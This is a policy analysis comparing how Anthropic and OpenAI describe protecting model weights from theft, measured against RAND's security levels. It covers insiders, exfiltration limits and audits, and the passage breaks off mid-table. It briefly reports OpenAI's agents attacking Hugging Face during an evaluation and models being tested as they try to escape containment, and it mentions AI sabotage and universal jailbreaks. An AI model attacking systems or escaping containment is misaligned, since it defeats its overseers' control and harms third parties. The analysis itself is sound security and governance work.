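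Anthropic does not appear to have ever equated ASL-3 with one of RAND's security levels. Version 2.2 listed the RAND report as one of several sources of guidance that the company would align with "where appropriate". When Anthropic later described how it had followed existing guidance, it listed certifications and US government standards but not RAND's benchmarks.

ASL-3 is closest by definition to RAND's SL3, at which a system can likely stop crime syndicates or insiders. The ASL-3 list matches this fairly well for outside criminals but falls short on insiders, because it excludes the employees best placed to steal the weights. Anthropic excludes groups with zero-days only if they also have state-level resources or backing, so an ordinary gang with a zero-day seems to remain in scope, and RAND wants SL3 companies to prepare for such a gang. Even where the list matches RAND's definition of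 SL3, that doesn't show that Anthropic's systems meet the SL3 benchmark.

Outsiders have also had to map ASL-4, the level Anthropic planned next, onto RAND's levels. *The Checklist*, an essay about what success in AI safety would involve, described a future ASL-4 that could withstand all but the most sophisticated attacks by states. A reader replied that this seemed roughly equivalent to SL4 and might not be enough for models that states would badly want.

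### Version 3.0 and the missing ASL-4

Under version 2.2, the ASL-4 Security Standard would protect against theft by states. Anthropic planned to specify it in a later update. Anthropic expected to need ASL-4 for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme, and it required at least ASL-4 for models that could dramatically speed up AI development.

Anthropic replaced its AI Safety Level (ASL) scheme in February 2026 with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a complete rewrite. For each dangerous capability, the current version, 3.4 (2026), separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The policy no longer defines numbered levels for future capabilities, but it still uses the name ASL-3 for the protections already in use, which Anthropic says it will maintain or improve.

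Anthropic now addresses protection against strong attackers mainly in its recommendations to the industry. It thinks developers would probably need security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, and for models that could automate the work of large research teams. The exact requirement would depend on the strongest plausible attackers not bound by a credible safety regime. For the new-weapons threshold, Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses. For automated research, it plans ambitious projects to explore security against the world's best-resourced attackers.

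Anthropic can therefore refer to SL4 without claiming to have reached it or promising to reach it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the reference to SL4 and the policy's advice to guard against insiders, including the chief executive. Both are recommendations, and the policy states that Anthropic "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one careful developer stops to build better defences while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections may set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, this reasoning displaced an earlier commitment to pause development and deployment if the required safeguards were not ready. The reasoning is stronger for pauses than for security.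 Theft of Anthropic's weights would add a dangerous copy to the world whatever its rivals had done, so stronger security has some value even if no other developer adopts it. Its cost is still a reason against it, as Nevo pointed out.

The new scheme isn't weaker in every case. For models that help people with basic training make known kinds of weapons, the industry recommendation is only to guard against opportunistic theft, but Anthropic plans to keep its stricter ASL-3 protections.

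### Roadmaps and risk reports

Version 3.0 also introduced two kinds of document that now contain much of the security detail. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that Anthropic describes as public targets, not hard commitments. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, describes the safeguards in place. Anthropic has promised either to follow those descriptions or to report noteworthy departures from them.

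Anthropic's Roadmap, as updated on 19 October 2026, sets a target of July 2027 for broadly hardening the company's systems against theft and tampering. The company aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of improvements. It recently added goals for the physical security of data centres because it is building more of its own. Anthropic also says in the Roadmap that its systems could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. That capability, for which it recommends SL4, could therefore arrive several months before the hardening is due.

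Anthropic has also been testing much stricter security arrangements. In May 2026 it postponed the first phase of this work from May to September to staff the general hardening first. It also said early discussions had made it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments and tried real types of work in them to measure the loss of productivity. It had not built matching physical security, but it had begun putting some of the necessary controls into production and planned to run models for use in isolated environments "in the near future". A second project checks that a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights, which would help detect tampering more than theft.

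The Risk Reports can show when a safeguard has failed. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the second report, Anthropic disclosed that its filters against weapons-related misuse had a gap for eleven months before it noticed. The gap was in ASL-3's deployment safeguards, not its weight security, but it shows how a company can sincerely describe a control as in force while part of it is not working. Version 2.2 would have required Anthropic to renew its approval of the safeguards once a year, so an eleven-month gap could occur between two renewals.

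Outside checks remain limited. Anthropic requires a full external review only when a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed its threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request one. About once a year, another outside party checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's procedures, but not whether the security is good enough.

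### Whether the policy grew vaguer

Since version 2.0 came out in October 2024, critics have complained that the RSP is replacing measures with themes. The table compares how three versions cover ASL-3 security.

| | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 2.2 (2025) | Version 3.4 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Non-state attackers, with some defence against states | Named groups in and out of scope | No list for ASL-3 |
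| Controls | A summary with some specific measures | Categories, with expected examples | "Noteworthy security controls" |
| Targeted attacks by states | Partly covered | Left to a future ASL-4 | SL4 or similar, recommended to the industry |

The first version required staff to access the weights through managed interfaces instead of downloading them, and required a limit on how much each set of login credentials could use a model. Anthropic says it dropped such requirements in 2024 so that it could adapt its safeguards as it learned more. It now calls a fixed list of controls for future models "overly rigid" and prefers to specify what a developer must argue and which attackers the argument must address.

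This is a fair defence of version 2.0. Nobody knew in 2023 which measures would work best, and a company that commits to the wrong ones wastes effort. At least one early critic changed his mind for this reason, and another reader pointed out that version 2.0 was much clearer than the previous version about whom the company had to stop. The policy had become vaguer about controls, but that is probably a good exchange for the added clarity if someone competent checks the result. The weakness was that Anthropic didn't have to let outsiders see that check.

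The defence is weaker for version 3.0 and its successors. If what matters is which attackers a safety argument addresses, the policy should keep its list of attackers, but the current version has none for ASL-3 and links to the May 2025 announcement instead. In the Roadmap, Anthropic repeats the old goal of being highly protected against "most attackers", now as something it hopes and expects to achieve, but readers have to consult the 2025 documents to find out which attackers those are.

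## OpenAI's published protections for model weights

OpenAI's closest equivalent to the ASL-3 Security Standard is Appendix C.3 of its policy on severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). In less than two pages, the appendix lists the security practices that OpenAI requires for models it rates High, the lower of its two capability thresholds. OpenAI also described how it protects weights in its June 2024 post on research infrastructure, a short May 2025 paper called *OpenAI for Countries: Our Approach to Security*, and the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026.

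OpenAI wrote these texts for different readers. It addressed the 2024 post to other AI labs and to security professionals, some of whom it hoped to hire. Appendix C.3 sets rules for OpenAI's own models. OpenAI for Countries is a programme for building AI infrastructure with other nations, and its security paper seems aimed at governments, especially the American officials who oversee export controls. The 2026 document is for regulators. A control that a later text leaves out may therefore still be in use, since OpenAI may have had no reason to mention it to those readers.

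The 2024 post covers only OpenAI's research environment, but it names many of the products the company used there. The later texts cover more of the company and name almost no products.

### Encryption

OpenAI did not say in its June 2024 post that it encrypts its weights. It mentioned key management services, but only for credentials and similar secrets. It probably did encrypt the weights, because the environment runs on Microsoft's Azure cloud, which encrypts stored data by default.

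OpenAI's wording on encryption has become more specific. "Data encryption" appears once in Appendix C.3, in a list of overlapping defences. A month later, the *OpenAI for Countries* paper mentioned "strong cryptographic safeguards" without saying what they protect. The *Frontier Governance Framework* says that OpenAI encrypts model weights "at rest and in transit", meaning in storage and while they move between machines.

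OpenAI's description is not very specific by RAND's standards. RAND asks for about as much at SL1, its lowest level. To tell whether OpenAI does more than that, a reader would need to know the length of the encryption keys, who can use them, and whether the weights are exposed while a model runs.

OpenAI used the phrase "hardware-backed security" in both of its 2025 texts. It could mean a dedicated device that protects encryption keys, which RAND expects at SL2, or processors that decrypt weights inside a sealed area, which RAND expects at SL4. It could also just mean the physical keys that staff use to log in. In Appendix C.3 the phrase comes right before "modern authentication standards", so it perhaps most likely means login keys there, but the *Countries* paper has no similar context to suggest a meaning.

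The 2026 wording is also ambiguous, because it refers to "unreleased model weights" without defining the term. It could mean the weights of models that OpenAI has not launched yet, or all weights that it has not published for download. Only the broader meaning includes the models behind ChatGPT. That meaning is probably the intended one, since the document mainly covers models that OpenAI has already deployed to customers.

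### Network isolation and egress

OpenAI gave its most detailed account of its network security in June 2024. The company blocks traffic to any internet destination outside an approved list. It also connects the storage that holds research weights through private links, which are routes inside the cloud provider's network. These links reduce the storage's exposure to the public internet and let OpenAI keep the approved list short.

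A short list matters because every approved destination is a possible way out. If the list included a public code-sharing site, for example, a thief with an account there might be able to upload stolen files. OpenAI also said it runs some higher-risk tasks under gVisor, software that adds a layer of isolation between a program and the machine it runs on.

Most of this detail is missing from the 2025 texts. Appendix C.3 includes "network segmentation and controls" and "workload isolation", but nothing specifically about outgoing data. In the *Countries* paper, OpenAI referred to "zero-trust architecture", in which systems check every request, including those from inside the company's own network. That makes it harder for an intruder to move around, but a reader can't tell from this term what data can leave. OpenAI did list "egress controls" in the July 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent, a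 product that carries out tasks on websites for its users, but it did not describe the controls. (A system card is the safety document that accompanies a new model or product.)

The *Frontier Governance Framework* adds that OpenAI runs models in sandboxes, or closed-off computing environments, "with restricted egress by default". This may be the 2024 rule in fewer words, or it may be a weaker rule, because outbound traffic can be restricted without being blocked. The 2026 wording is less precise, but it seems to apply beyond the research environment.

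OpenAI also wrote in 2026 that it limits the rate of access to model parameters through interfaces. This is probably different from Anthropic's cap on outgoing bandwidth, because the sentence concerns authorised staff who reach the parameters through an interface, and the limit could apply to the number of requests they make. None of the four texts contains a limit on how much data can leave OpenAI's systems. A bandwidth cap slows transfers to approved destinations, which a list of approved destinations does not do, but it still allows a slow transfer to any destination.

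Press reports suggest that OpenAI went further than its 2025 texts indicate. The technology news site The Decoder, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that OpenAI kept internal systems offline unless someone had explicitly approved internet access. The change reportedly followed accusations that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used OpenAI's models to develop its own. If the report is right, OpenAI controlled which systems could connect to the internet, as well as which destinations they could reach.

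According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company has restructured its research systems so that it can cut whole clusters off from the internet. It did this to contain its own models, but the barrier should also hinder anyone trying to send weights out of a cluster. The barrier can't be the only protection, since OpenAI still has to move finished weights to the machines that serve customers.

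### Physical security

The 2024 post does not discuss physical security. Microsoft presumably handles much of it, since the research environment runs on Azure. Appendix C.3 lists "Physical and datacenter security" as one of several layers, and in the *Countries* paper OpenAI promised to keep investing in measures that "address physical security". Only the *Frontier Governance Framework* mentions specific mechanisms, namely "access controls and inspections" at the infrastructure that hosts the models.

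That is an improvement, although the phrase could describe either a well-run commercial data centre or a site built to withstand an armed raid. OpenAI has not said whether it plans for the armed break-ins and side-channel attacks that RAND adds at SL4. The Decoder's account of the *Financial Times* report also mentions biometric access controls, which the *Frontier Governance Framework* does not.

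Physical security matters more when a company places models in other countries, where it may have less control over the site. OpenAI acknowledged this indirectly when it wrote that some advanced models may carry risks "incompatible with certain deployment environments", and that it would evaluate the risk before each deployment of a new model. It could therefore decline to send a model to a site, but it did not publish the conditions a site must meet. Anthropic has published at least some categories of control that a partner hosting its models must have.

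### Monitoring and software changes

In 2024 OpenAI kept most details of its detection tools secret but said that its identity system flags unusual logins. Appendix C.3 also lists continuous monitoring of security logs and staff on call around the clock. The ChatGPT agent system card names three internal teams, which cover detection and response, threat intelligence, and insider risk. By 2026 OpenAI listed internal monitoring for "anomalous activity" under insider threats.

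The later texts give more detail about who is watching but little about how quickly they would act. This omission is significant because a company's ability to stop a large transfer depends on how fast the data moves and how soon someone notices. OpenAI has published neither figure for theft of its weights. For a related problem, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a target of raising an alert within 30 minutes after OpenAI's monitoring of its own models surfaces something worrying. If OpenAI can publish that target where attackers and rival companies can read it, it could probably publish a similar one for a suspected theft.

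The 2024 post also covers changes to the software that runs the infrastructure, another possible route to the weights. OpenAI restricted who could create or trigger the automated systems that build and test this software, and it required more than one person to approve code before deployment. It also stored the intended configuration of its infrastructure as code and enforced it on every change, usually several times a day, so mistaken changes to settings would tend not to last long. This is a useful defence, given how often RAND expects even amateurs to succeed by exploiting configuration mistakes.

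In Appendix C.3, OpenAI requires a formal process for authorising and testing changes, and says that changes to critical infrastructure "should undergo multi-person approval". It also requires checks on suppliers and third-party software libraries. The security chapter of the *Frontier Governance Framework* covers neither software changes nor suppliers. Anthropic highlighted four controls in its ASL-3 report, including change management, so OpenAI's current account is less complete in this area than both Anthropic's and its own earlier one.

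### Red teaming and audits

In June 2024 OpenAI said that internal and external red teams, which attack an organisation's systems with its permission to find weaknesses, tested the controls of its research environment. It also said that an outside consultancy had carried out a penetration test there. In February 2025 OpenAI added that a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report flaws, helped protect its training environments and most valuable algorithmic secrets.

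In Appendix C.3, OpenAI extended this testing to "corporate, research, and product systems", which closes a gap in the 2024 post. It also requires outside auditors to check its controls regularly. In 2026 it said it validates its controls through red teaming, penetration testing and vulnerability scanning, along with two general security credentials.

The list of tests has grown, but OpenAI has not added the information that would make any of them good evidence. None of the four texts names a tester or gives a test's date, limits, or result. How much a test shows also depends heavily on the access the testers start with. At SL3, RAND would give them an employee's credentials and inside knowledge of the system. A team that starts on the public internet without either faces a much harder task, so its failure to break in would show much less about how the company would fare against an insider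 or a stolen account.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. Since then, OpenAI has had teams of its strongest models continuously try to escape their containment and reach the live internet. This tests some of the barriers that someone stealing the weights would face, but not how a human intruder would first get in.

### The controls side by side

The table applies the five questions to OpenAI's clearest claim about each control. "General audits" means that OpenAI cited outside assessments of its overall security without linking them to that control.

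| OpenAI's clearest claim | Asset | Adversary | Control | In force | Evidence | Nearest part of ASL-3 | Nearest RAND benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption in storage and in transit (2026) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | General audits | Perimeters and access controls, as a category | 128-bit keys at SL1; 256-bit keys, specially protected, at SL2 |
| Outgoing traffic only to approved destinations (2024) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Test by an unnamed firm | Cap on outgoing bandwidth, preliminary in May 2025 | Few copies, on unshared machines, at SL3; output limited by hardware at SL4 |
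| Access controls and inspections at hosting sites (2026) | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | General audits | Physical attacks, including coercion of staff, in the threat analysis | Physically separate environment at SL4 |
| Monitoring for anomalous activity (2026) | Yes | Insiders | Partly | Yes | General audits | Central security logs and decoy systems | Searches for stray copies at SL2, unless the company blocks them |
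| Penetration test of the research environment (2024) | Yes | No | Yes | Done, undated | No findings | Penetration tests, without published results | Elite outside team at SL3; attempts to extract the weights at SL4 |

OpenAI's disclosures are fairly clear about which assets are protected and whether a control is in force, but they are weakest on adversaries. Anthropic did not name an attacker for each control either, but its list of attackers in and out of scope applies to all of ASL-3. Each RAND security level also identifies the attacker it addresses. OpenAI's disclosures include no equivalent for its controls.

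The last column shows how much more OpenAI would have to disclose before anyone could place a control on RAND's scale. It doesn't show that OpenAI has reached only the levels its claims match, since a company with excellent key protection could publish the same sentence about encryption as a company with ordinary protection.

### "Illustrative" and "required"

Appendix C's title begins with "Illustrative", and in the opening paragraph OpenAI calls the contents examples, says that many of the techniques need further research, and warns readers not to treat the safeguards as "a definitive or comprehensive list". But OpenAI introduces the security practices in C.3 with "We will require the following practices for High capability models".

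The second statement probably takes precedence. OpenAI offers "possible examples" of safeguards it "could consider" in the parts of the appendix about misuse and misaligned models, but doesn't use that language about security. The main text also requires security controls "meeting High standard (Appendix C.3)" for all three kinds of dangerous capability that OpenAI tracks. For one of these, AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research), security controls are the only safeguard listed at the High threshold. If C.3 were only illustrative, a model could cross that threshold without OpenAI having to do anything definite. However, the appendix's title covers "controls" as well as safeguards, and OpenAI could have put C.3 elsewhere to avoid the ambiguity, which both support reading C.3 as illustrative.

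Even if C.3 is binding, much of it would be hard to violate, because a wide range of companies could sincerely claim to do what it asks of OpenAI, such as "embrace" zero-trust principles and "adopt a layered security strategy". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on AI Lab Watch, a blog that follows AI companies' safety practices, calls it "impossible to evaluate security level based on principles like these". That seems right. RAND's benchmarks are also only guidance, but someone inside the company could check whether a key is 256 bits long or whether researchers can still make their own copies of the weights. It is much less clear how anyone would check whether OpenAI has embraced zero-trust principles.

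A few of the requirements in C.3 are firmer. OpenAI would clearly violate them if it let employees log in with only a password, left its security logs unmonitored overnight, or never hired outside auditors. The word "must" appears three times in the list, always about access. But C.3 is weaker on approvals than the 2024 post, and says only that access to models "may require additional approvals".

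OpenAI also decides for itself whether it has met the standard. Its internal Safety Advisory Group recommends whether safeguards are sufficient, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. Leadership can decide without the group, though OpenAI's board may reverse the decision. Anthropic didn't need an outsider's agreement under ASL-3 either.

The *Frontier Governance Framework* calls its table of security measures "non-exhaustive", which is a much weaker qualification than "illustrative" because it means only that OpenAI may do more than it lists. Most of the table is written in the present tense, as a description of what OpenAI does. Some of the wording is looser, such as the statements that OpenAI implements "appropriate" mitigations and "may" monitor and log the granting of access through interfaces. Still, the 2026 text is better evidence than C.3 that a control exists, though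 weaker evidence that OpenAI considers itself obliged to have it.

The two documents remain in use together. OpenAI wrote in 2026 that it would keep developing the Preparedness Framework, including where its practices go beyond what the law requires. In August it said it would revise the framework again to bring monitoring, alignment and security together, but it does not appear to have published a new version yet.

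OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025 and treated it as High in biology, which was an obvious opportunity to show how its actual security practices corresponded to the required ones. The system card has a short section on protecting the weights, but OpenAI did not say there that it had met the standard in C.3. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent* also noted this and called the section's main paragraph "vacuous". That is a little harsh, since OpenAI named some categories of control and the teams responsible for them, though not in a way that would let anyone check C.3 item by item.

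OpenAI chose to disclose much more about its safeguards against misuse in the rest of the same system card. It reported that the UK government's AI Security Institute had found seven universal attacks on its biological safeguards, and that OpenAI had patched all seven. It also gave error rates for its filters and described four areas of remaining risk, all of which concern misuse of the product rather than theft of the weights. Anthropic's ASL-3 documents also give more detail about misuse safeguards than about weight security.

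### No outside attacker named

The "Threat Model" section of OpenAI's June 2024 post explains what the company wanted to protect and why researchers needed convenient access, but not who might attack or how, which a threat model would normally cover. OpenAI came closest to identifying an attacker in a later passage, where it said that its approval rules reduce the risk of "unauthorized internal access and employee account compromise". Many kinds of attacker could use a compromised account to get into the company.

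The later texts add little about potential attackers. In Appendix C.3, OpenAI aims to protect against "external and internal adversaries". The *Countries* paper lists insider threats and "advanced cyber risks". The *Frontier Governance Framework* identifies insiders as employees and contractors but names no class of outside attacker. The Preparedness Framework mentions professional hackers and terrorists, but only as people who might use a model to cause harm, not as people who might steal one.

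OpenAI must have some limit in mind when it refers to "external and internal adversaries", because the literal phrase would include the top-priority operations of the most capable states, and RAND thought in 2024 that no company could yet defend against those. C.3 requires OpenAI to keep threat models that map the ways an attacker could reach a frontier model, so it should already have an internal document that says which attackers it considers. It could publish that part without revealing its defences.

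Without such a limit, readers cannot easily tell what would count as a failure of OpenAI's protections. If a criminal gang stole Anthropic's weights, readers could conclude that Anthropic had missed its stated goal. They could not conclude this about a theft by a foreign intelligence service in an operation designed for Anthropic, because Anthropic had said that ASL-3 did not cover such an attack. If either attacker stole OpenAI's weights, readers could not tell from its published texts whether the company had expected to prevent the theft.

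### The promised public summaries

Appendix C.3 contains one promise that goes further than anything in Anthropic's ASL-3 standard. OpenAI promised to share "security findings, remediation efforts, and key metrics" from internal and independent audits within the company, and to summarise them publicly. Anthropic's standard required it only to plan audits and report the findings to its own management. AI Lab Watch complained that C.3 "crucially lacks accountability stuff", which is a bit harsh, since regular outside audits with public summaries would provide a fair amount of accountability.

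The summaries are hard to find, which makes the complaint look stronger. The ChatGPT agent system card has no audit findings about weight security. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, published 13 months after the promise, lists the kinds of assessment that OpenAI uses but no finding, repair or metric from any of them. The August 2026 post comes closer, because in it OpenAI said that it had removed potentially vulnerable shared services from its research environment and reduced the number of standing privileges, meaning permissions that stay active when nobody needs them. However, OpenAI made these repairs after an incident and did not present them as the results of an audit.

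The lack of a summary in OpenAI's main security documents doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its promise, because it may have published one elsewhere. But a summary missing from those documents is of little use to the public. A useful summary could be short, giving the month of the audit, the systems it covered, the number of serious problems and how many OpenAI had fixed. The promise is also hard to enforce, because OpenAI committed to publishing summaries only "periodically", which sets no deadline.

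## Insider access in the three accounts

The word "insider" covers people who threaten a company in different ways. A careless employee means no harm but installs the wrong program or leaves a password where someone can find it. A lone thief takes the model weights for money, revenge or a cause. An employee recruited or coerced by a state may behave like a lone thief but has help from an intelligence service. A senior person may not need to steal anything, because they can change the rules about who gets access.

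A measure that stops one of these people may do little to stop another. Security training helps the careless employee but may only teach a thief which rules the company enforces. Requiring a colleague's consent hinders theft by an engineer more than theft by an executive who manages that colleague.

### Recruitment and carelessness in RAND's account

RAND lists five attack vectors that target people rather than machines. An attacker can bribe or persuade an employee, extort one, or train an agent to apply for a job. An attacker can also pay the company's leaders for secret access or gain leverage over the company, for example as an investor who pushes it to adopt a partner's software. In these last two cases, the person who grants access may be an executive acting within their authority.

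Recruiters don't have to say whom they work for. RAND gives the example of an employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast. An adversary could approach that person with a scheme that supposedly slows it down. An attacker can also begin extortion by persuading someone to copy a file that seems harmless, then threatening to report it unless the person does more. An employee may therefore be working for a state without knowing it, which makes it hard for a company to plan for lone thieves without also planning for state recruits.

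RAND attributes a large part of insider risk to people with no bad intentions. In the breach of LastPass, a company that stores passwords, attackers used a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer. A fix for the flaw had been available for more than two years. The attackers recorded what the employee typed, including a password, which they used to reach sensitive company material.

After hearing from several experts, RAND also worried about "break glass" access, which a company keeps for emergencies, administration or legal compliance. For instance, someone in the legal department might be able to obtain every encryption key, even though researchers need approval for each request. That person may know little about computer security and would be an attractive target.

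The table gives the main measures in RAND's benchmarks that bear on insiders. Each level includes those below it.

| Level | Access to weights | Staff and other people |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Only the permissions each person needs; a record of access | Basic security training for new employees |
| SL2 | Relevant staff only, though this can mean the whole development team; physical login keys; logs that nobody can edit | Regular training; mock attacks to find employees who break the rules |
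| SL3 | Restricted interfaces; approval by several people; manual and automated monitoring | An insider-threat programme; a way to report concerns; tests in which a hired team plays an insider |
| SL4 | Time for review before sensitive actions take effect; logs protected by hardware | Occasional tests of employees' integrity; vetting of investors and others with influence |
| SL5 | Supervision for everyone; no alternative way to retrieve keys | Protection for executives and people who handle sensitive material |

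RAND's training at SL1 and SL2 helps with carelessness, but its levels don't address deliberate theft by employees until SL3, or recruitment by states until SL4. Only SL5 bans alternative ways to retrieve keys, a ban that would close the "break glass" route.

### What an authorised person can do at SL3

At SL3, RAND wants even authorised staff to work with the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. RAND offers three ways to do this.

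A company can limit staff to functions that its security team has reviewed, such as one that accepts text and returns the model's answer. The review has to consider repeated use, because an engineer could read all of the model's weights by repeatedly running a function that reads only one.

Another option is to let researchers run any code in a secure environment that limits its output. In RAND's example, each approved researcher can export one gigabyte a month, and there are perhaps 50 such accounts. One researcher would need about 83 years to remove a one-terabyte model. Fifty working together would need 20 months, or two months to remove a tenth of the file, which might be enough to be dangerous. RAND also suggests an overall limit of less than 1% of the weights' size per year, which is less than ten gigabytes for this model. Fifty researchers using their full quotas would reach ten gigabytes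 in about six days. The personal quota is therefore a good defence against a lone thief, but the company needs the overall limit to deal with a group.

The third option gives engineers free use of the weights on an isolated network, in a room where security staff make sure no storage device enters or leaves. RAND thinks this suits the most flexible research but is expensive and hard to expand.

All three options would disrupt ordinary work. RAND notes that popular software for debugging models and studying their inner workings gives the user full access to the weights, so it could not be used under any of the three. RAND's experts also disagreed sharply about how many people should have access. Some said that weights could not be secure unless the number fell to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. Better interfaces make this disagreement less important,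 because a researcher who can use a model but not copy it is less of a risk.

### Two-party authorization at Anthropic

Anthropic's October 2024 plan describes two-party authorization for access to model weights. An employee who needs the weights would use a physical login device, state a reason and get another employee's approval. The company would then grant temporary access with the fewest permissions needed. Nobody would keep permanent, high-level access to the weights.

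The same plan required a second person to review the code that runs in Anthropic's live systems. Without that check, an engineer who couldn't open the weights might write a program to open them. Anthropic also planned research tools without direct access to the weights, manual monitoring of who uses them, and a programme that encourages staff to report insider risks. Its ASL-3 report of May 2025 described two-party authorization as in place.

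These are sensible defences against a lone thief, and they resemble what RAND recommends at SL3. But the ASL-3 standard doesn't require Anthropic to show that they would stop such a thief.

### The amendment of 14 May 2025

Before version 2.2 of the RSP, the only insiders Anthropic explicitly excluded from the ASL-3 Security Standard were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The amended footnote excludes all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic classes insiders as "sophisticated", whatever their skill, if they have continuing access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. It classes all other insiders as "basic".

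An expert hacker in the marketing department therefore counts as a basic insider, while a researcher who knows nothing about hacking but can request access counts as a sophisticated one. The ASL-3 standard is meant to protect against the marketing employee, unless a state has compromised him or her, but not against the researcher. Anthropic's two-party authorization mainly restricts people like the researcher, who are best placed to steal the weights, but Anthropic did not claim under ASL-3 that this measure was sufficient.

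Anthropic gave its reasons in the changelog. At this level, it was worried about many people using a model without safeguards to make weapons, and it thought a universal jailbreak (a way past the safeguards on almost any question) was a more likely cause than theft. It also argued that few employees could steal the model, so leaving them out added little risk. For models that could automate junior researchers' work, it was more concerned about sabotage by the AI.

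The point about jailbreaks is a reasonable way to set priorities, but it applies equally to theft by criminals, whom the standard still covers. It also gives too little weight to the risk that a thief would pass the model on. The small number of potential thieves is a better argument, because a company can vet and watch a small group. But Anthropic did not say how small the group was, and "can request" may include many people who have never accessed the weights.

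Critics have suspected that Anthropic narrowed the standard because it could not otherwise have met it. Later the same month, Anthropic announced that it had activated ASL-3. The timing is only weak evidence of the motive, because a company preparing to certify itself would also have reason to look closely at its definitions. The policy's executive summary still described the goal as being highly protected against non-state attackers and did not mention the exception, so anyone who read only the summary would have expected more protection than the footnote supports.

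### Hacked and recruited insiders

The main objection to the amendment is that outsiders can attack through insiders. If Anthropic can't stop an engineer from taking the weights, it may not be able to stop a criminal gang that controls the engineer's laptop or has bribed the engineer.

These two routes raise different problems. When a gang hijacks a laptop, the attack can fairly be read as still in scope, because the attacker is a gang. The objection is then practical. A company with weak defences against its engineers probably also has weak defences against people impersonating them. This is largely right, but an impostor's malware can set off an alarm, a stranger may not know how the systems work, and a remote attacker may not be able to touch the physical login device.

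Anthropic's standard leaves unclear whether it covers criminals who bribe an employee. It includes organised crime and corporate espionage teams in its list of attackers, but it excludes sophisticated insiders, a category that includes an engineer they bribe. For states, the policy explicitly excludes attacks through "insider compromise", but it has no such clause for criminals. Bribery is not an unusual technique, so the ambiguity weakens the standard considerably.

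A later critic went further and argued that Anthropic was probably failing its own standard. Anthropic's models run in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. An executive at one of them could, in principle, give a corporate espionage team physical access to the machines that hold the weights. The team would not need state backing or an unknown software flaw, so the exclusion for the strongest non-state groups would not apply. The critic thought an attempt unlikely, but pointed out that Anthropic had promised protection against corporate espionage teams without an exception for unlikely attacks.

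A defender of the policy replied that the scenario was out of scope because people at a cloud provider who have access to the machines are also insiders. CISA's broad definition of an insider supports this reading. The critic answered that almost nobody outside Anthropic would read the footnote that way, and guessed that this reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people instead of perhaps 50 to 100.

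The critic's argument about the wording is stronger, because Anthropic attached the footnote to the words "internal employees" and covered partners' environments under a separate criterion, which requires the models there to meet the rest of the standard. But the defender is more convincing about the risk, since a large technology company would have a great deal to lose, legally and commercially, by stealing from its own customer. That would justify excluding the scenario, but Anthropic should have done so in words that outsiders would understand. The defender accepted that a later version should be clearer. The rewritten 2026 policy doesn't list attackers for ASL-3, so it doesn't settle the question.

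### AccessManager and OpenAI's later claims

OpenAI's fullest account of insider access is its description of AccessManager, an internal tool that handles requests for permissions. According to OpenAI's June 2024 post, employees search for the resource they need, and the tool uses GPT-4 to suggest a role that would give access to it. The tool then sends the request to the approvers named in the policy for that resource. For access to model weight storage, more than one person must approve, and the permission expires unless someone renews it.

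Employees who can't find the right narrow permission tend to ask for a broad one and keep it because it is convenient. GPT-4 helps them find the narrow one, which reduces what a thief, or someone using a stolen account, could reach. The model could also suggest the wrong role, so OpenAI has people check the request. OpenAI requires the stricter check by several people only if the role's policy calls for it, so someone has to classify the roles correctly. An administrator who could mark a sensitive role as ordinary might remove the need for further approvals, and OpenAI doesn't describe who can change these classifications.

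The Preparedness Framework of April 2025 uses a looser phrase, "may require additional approvals". This could mean that some kinds of access need more approvals than others, which would be consistent with AccessManager, or that approvals are optional. An employee who gave access without a second approval would therefore not clearly have broken the requirement.

The *Frontier Governance Framework* of 2026 again includes multi-party approval, this time without the word "may". OpenAI adds that it keeps detailed logs, regularly reviews who may access model parameters through interfaces, and monitors for anomalies. It also screens employees and contractors and trains them regularly.

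Each of these measures could be thorough or minimal. Screening could mean a single criminal record check before hiring, or repeated vetting for debts, threats and foreign contacts. Only repeated vetting has much chance of finding an employee whom a state recruits three years into the job. Monitoring for anomalies works best when theft looks different from normal work, but researchers who handle weights may move very large files every week. Press reports in 2025 described tighter internal rules at OpenAI, but the company's own texts don't give enough detail to show how strict its insider programme is.

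OpenAI's entry also leaves out partners' employees. OpenAI's research environment runs on Microsoft's cloud, so the question critics asked Anthropic about such employees applies to OpenAI too.

| Insider | RAND | Anthropic under version 2.2 | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless employee | From SL1, mainly through training | In scope only without access to weights | Training, and approvals that limit the harm from a stolen account |
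| Lone thief | From SL3 | In scope only without access to weights | Included under "insider threats", with no limit stated |
| State recruit | From SL4 | Out of scope | Not mentioned separately |
| Senior person | Partly, mostly from SL4 | No separate treatment | No separate treatment |

### How many people, and who watches them

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic says in these documents how many people can access the weights. The number matters a great deal, even with a rule that two people must agree. Suppose, for illustration, that one employee in 200 would steal the weights given the chance, and that employees' intentions are independent.

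| People with access | Chance of at least one thief | Chance of at least two |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 0.5% |
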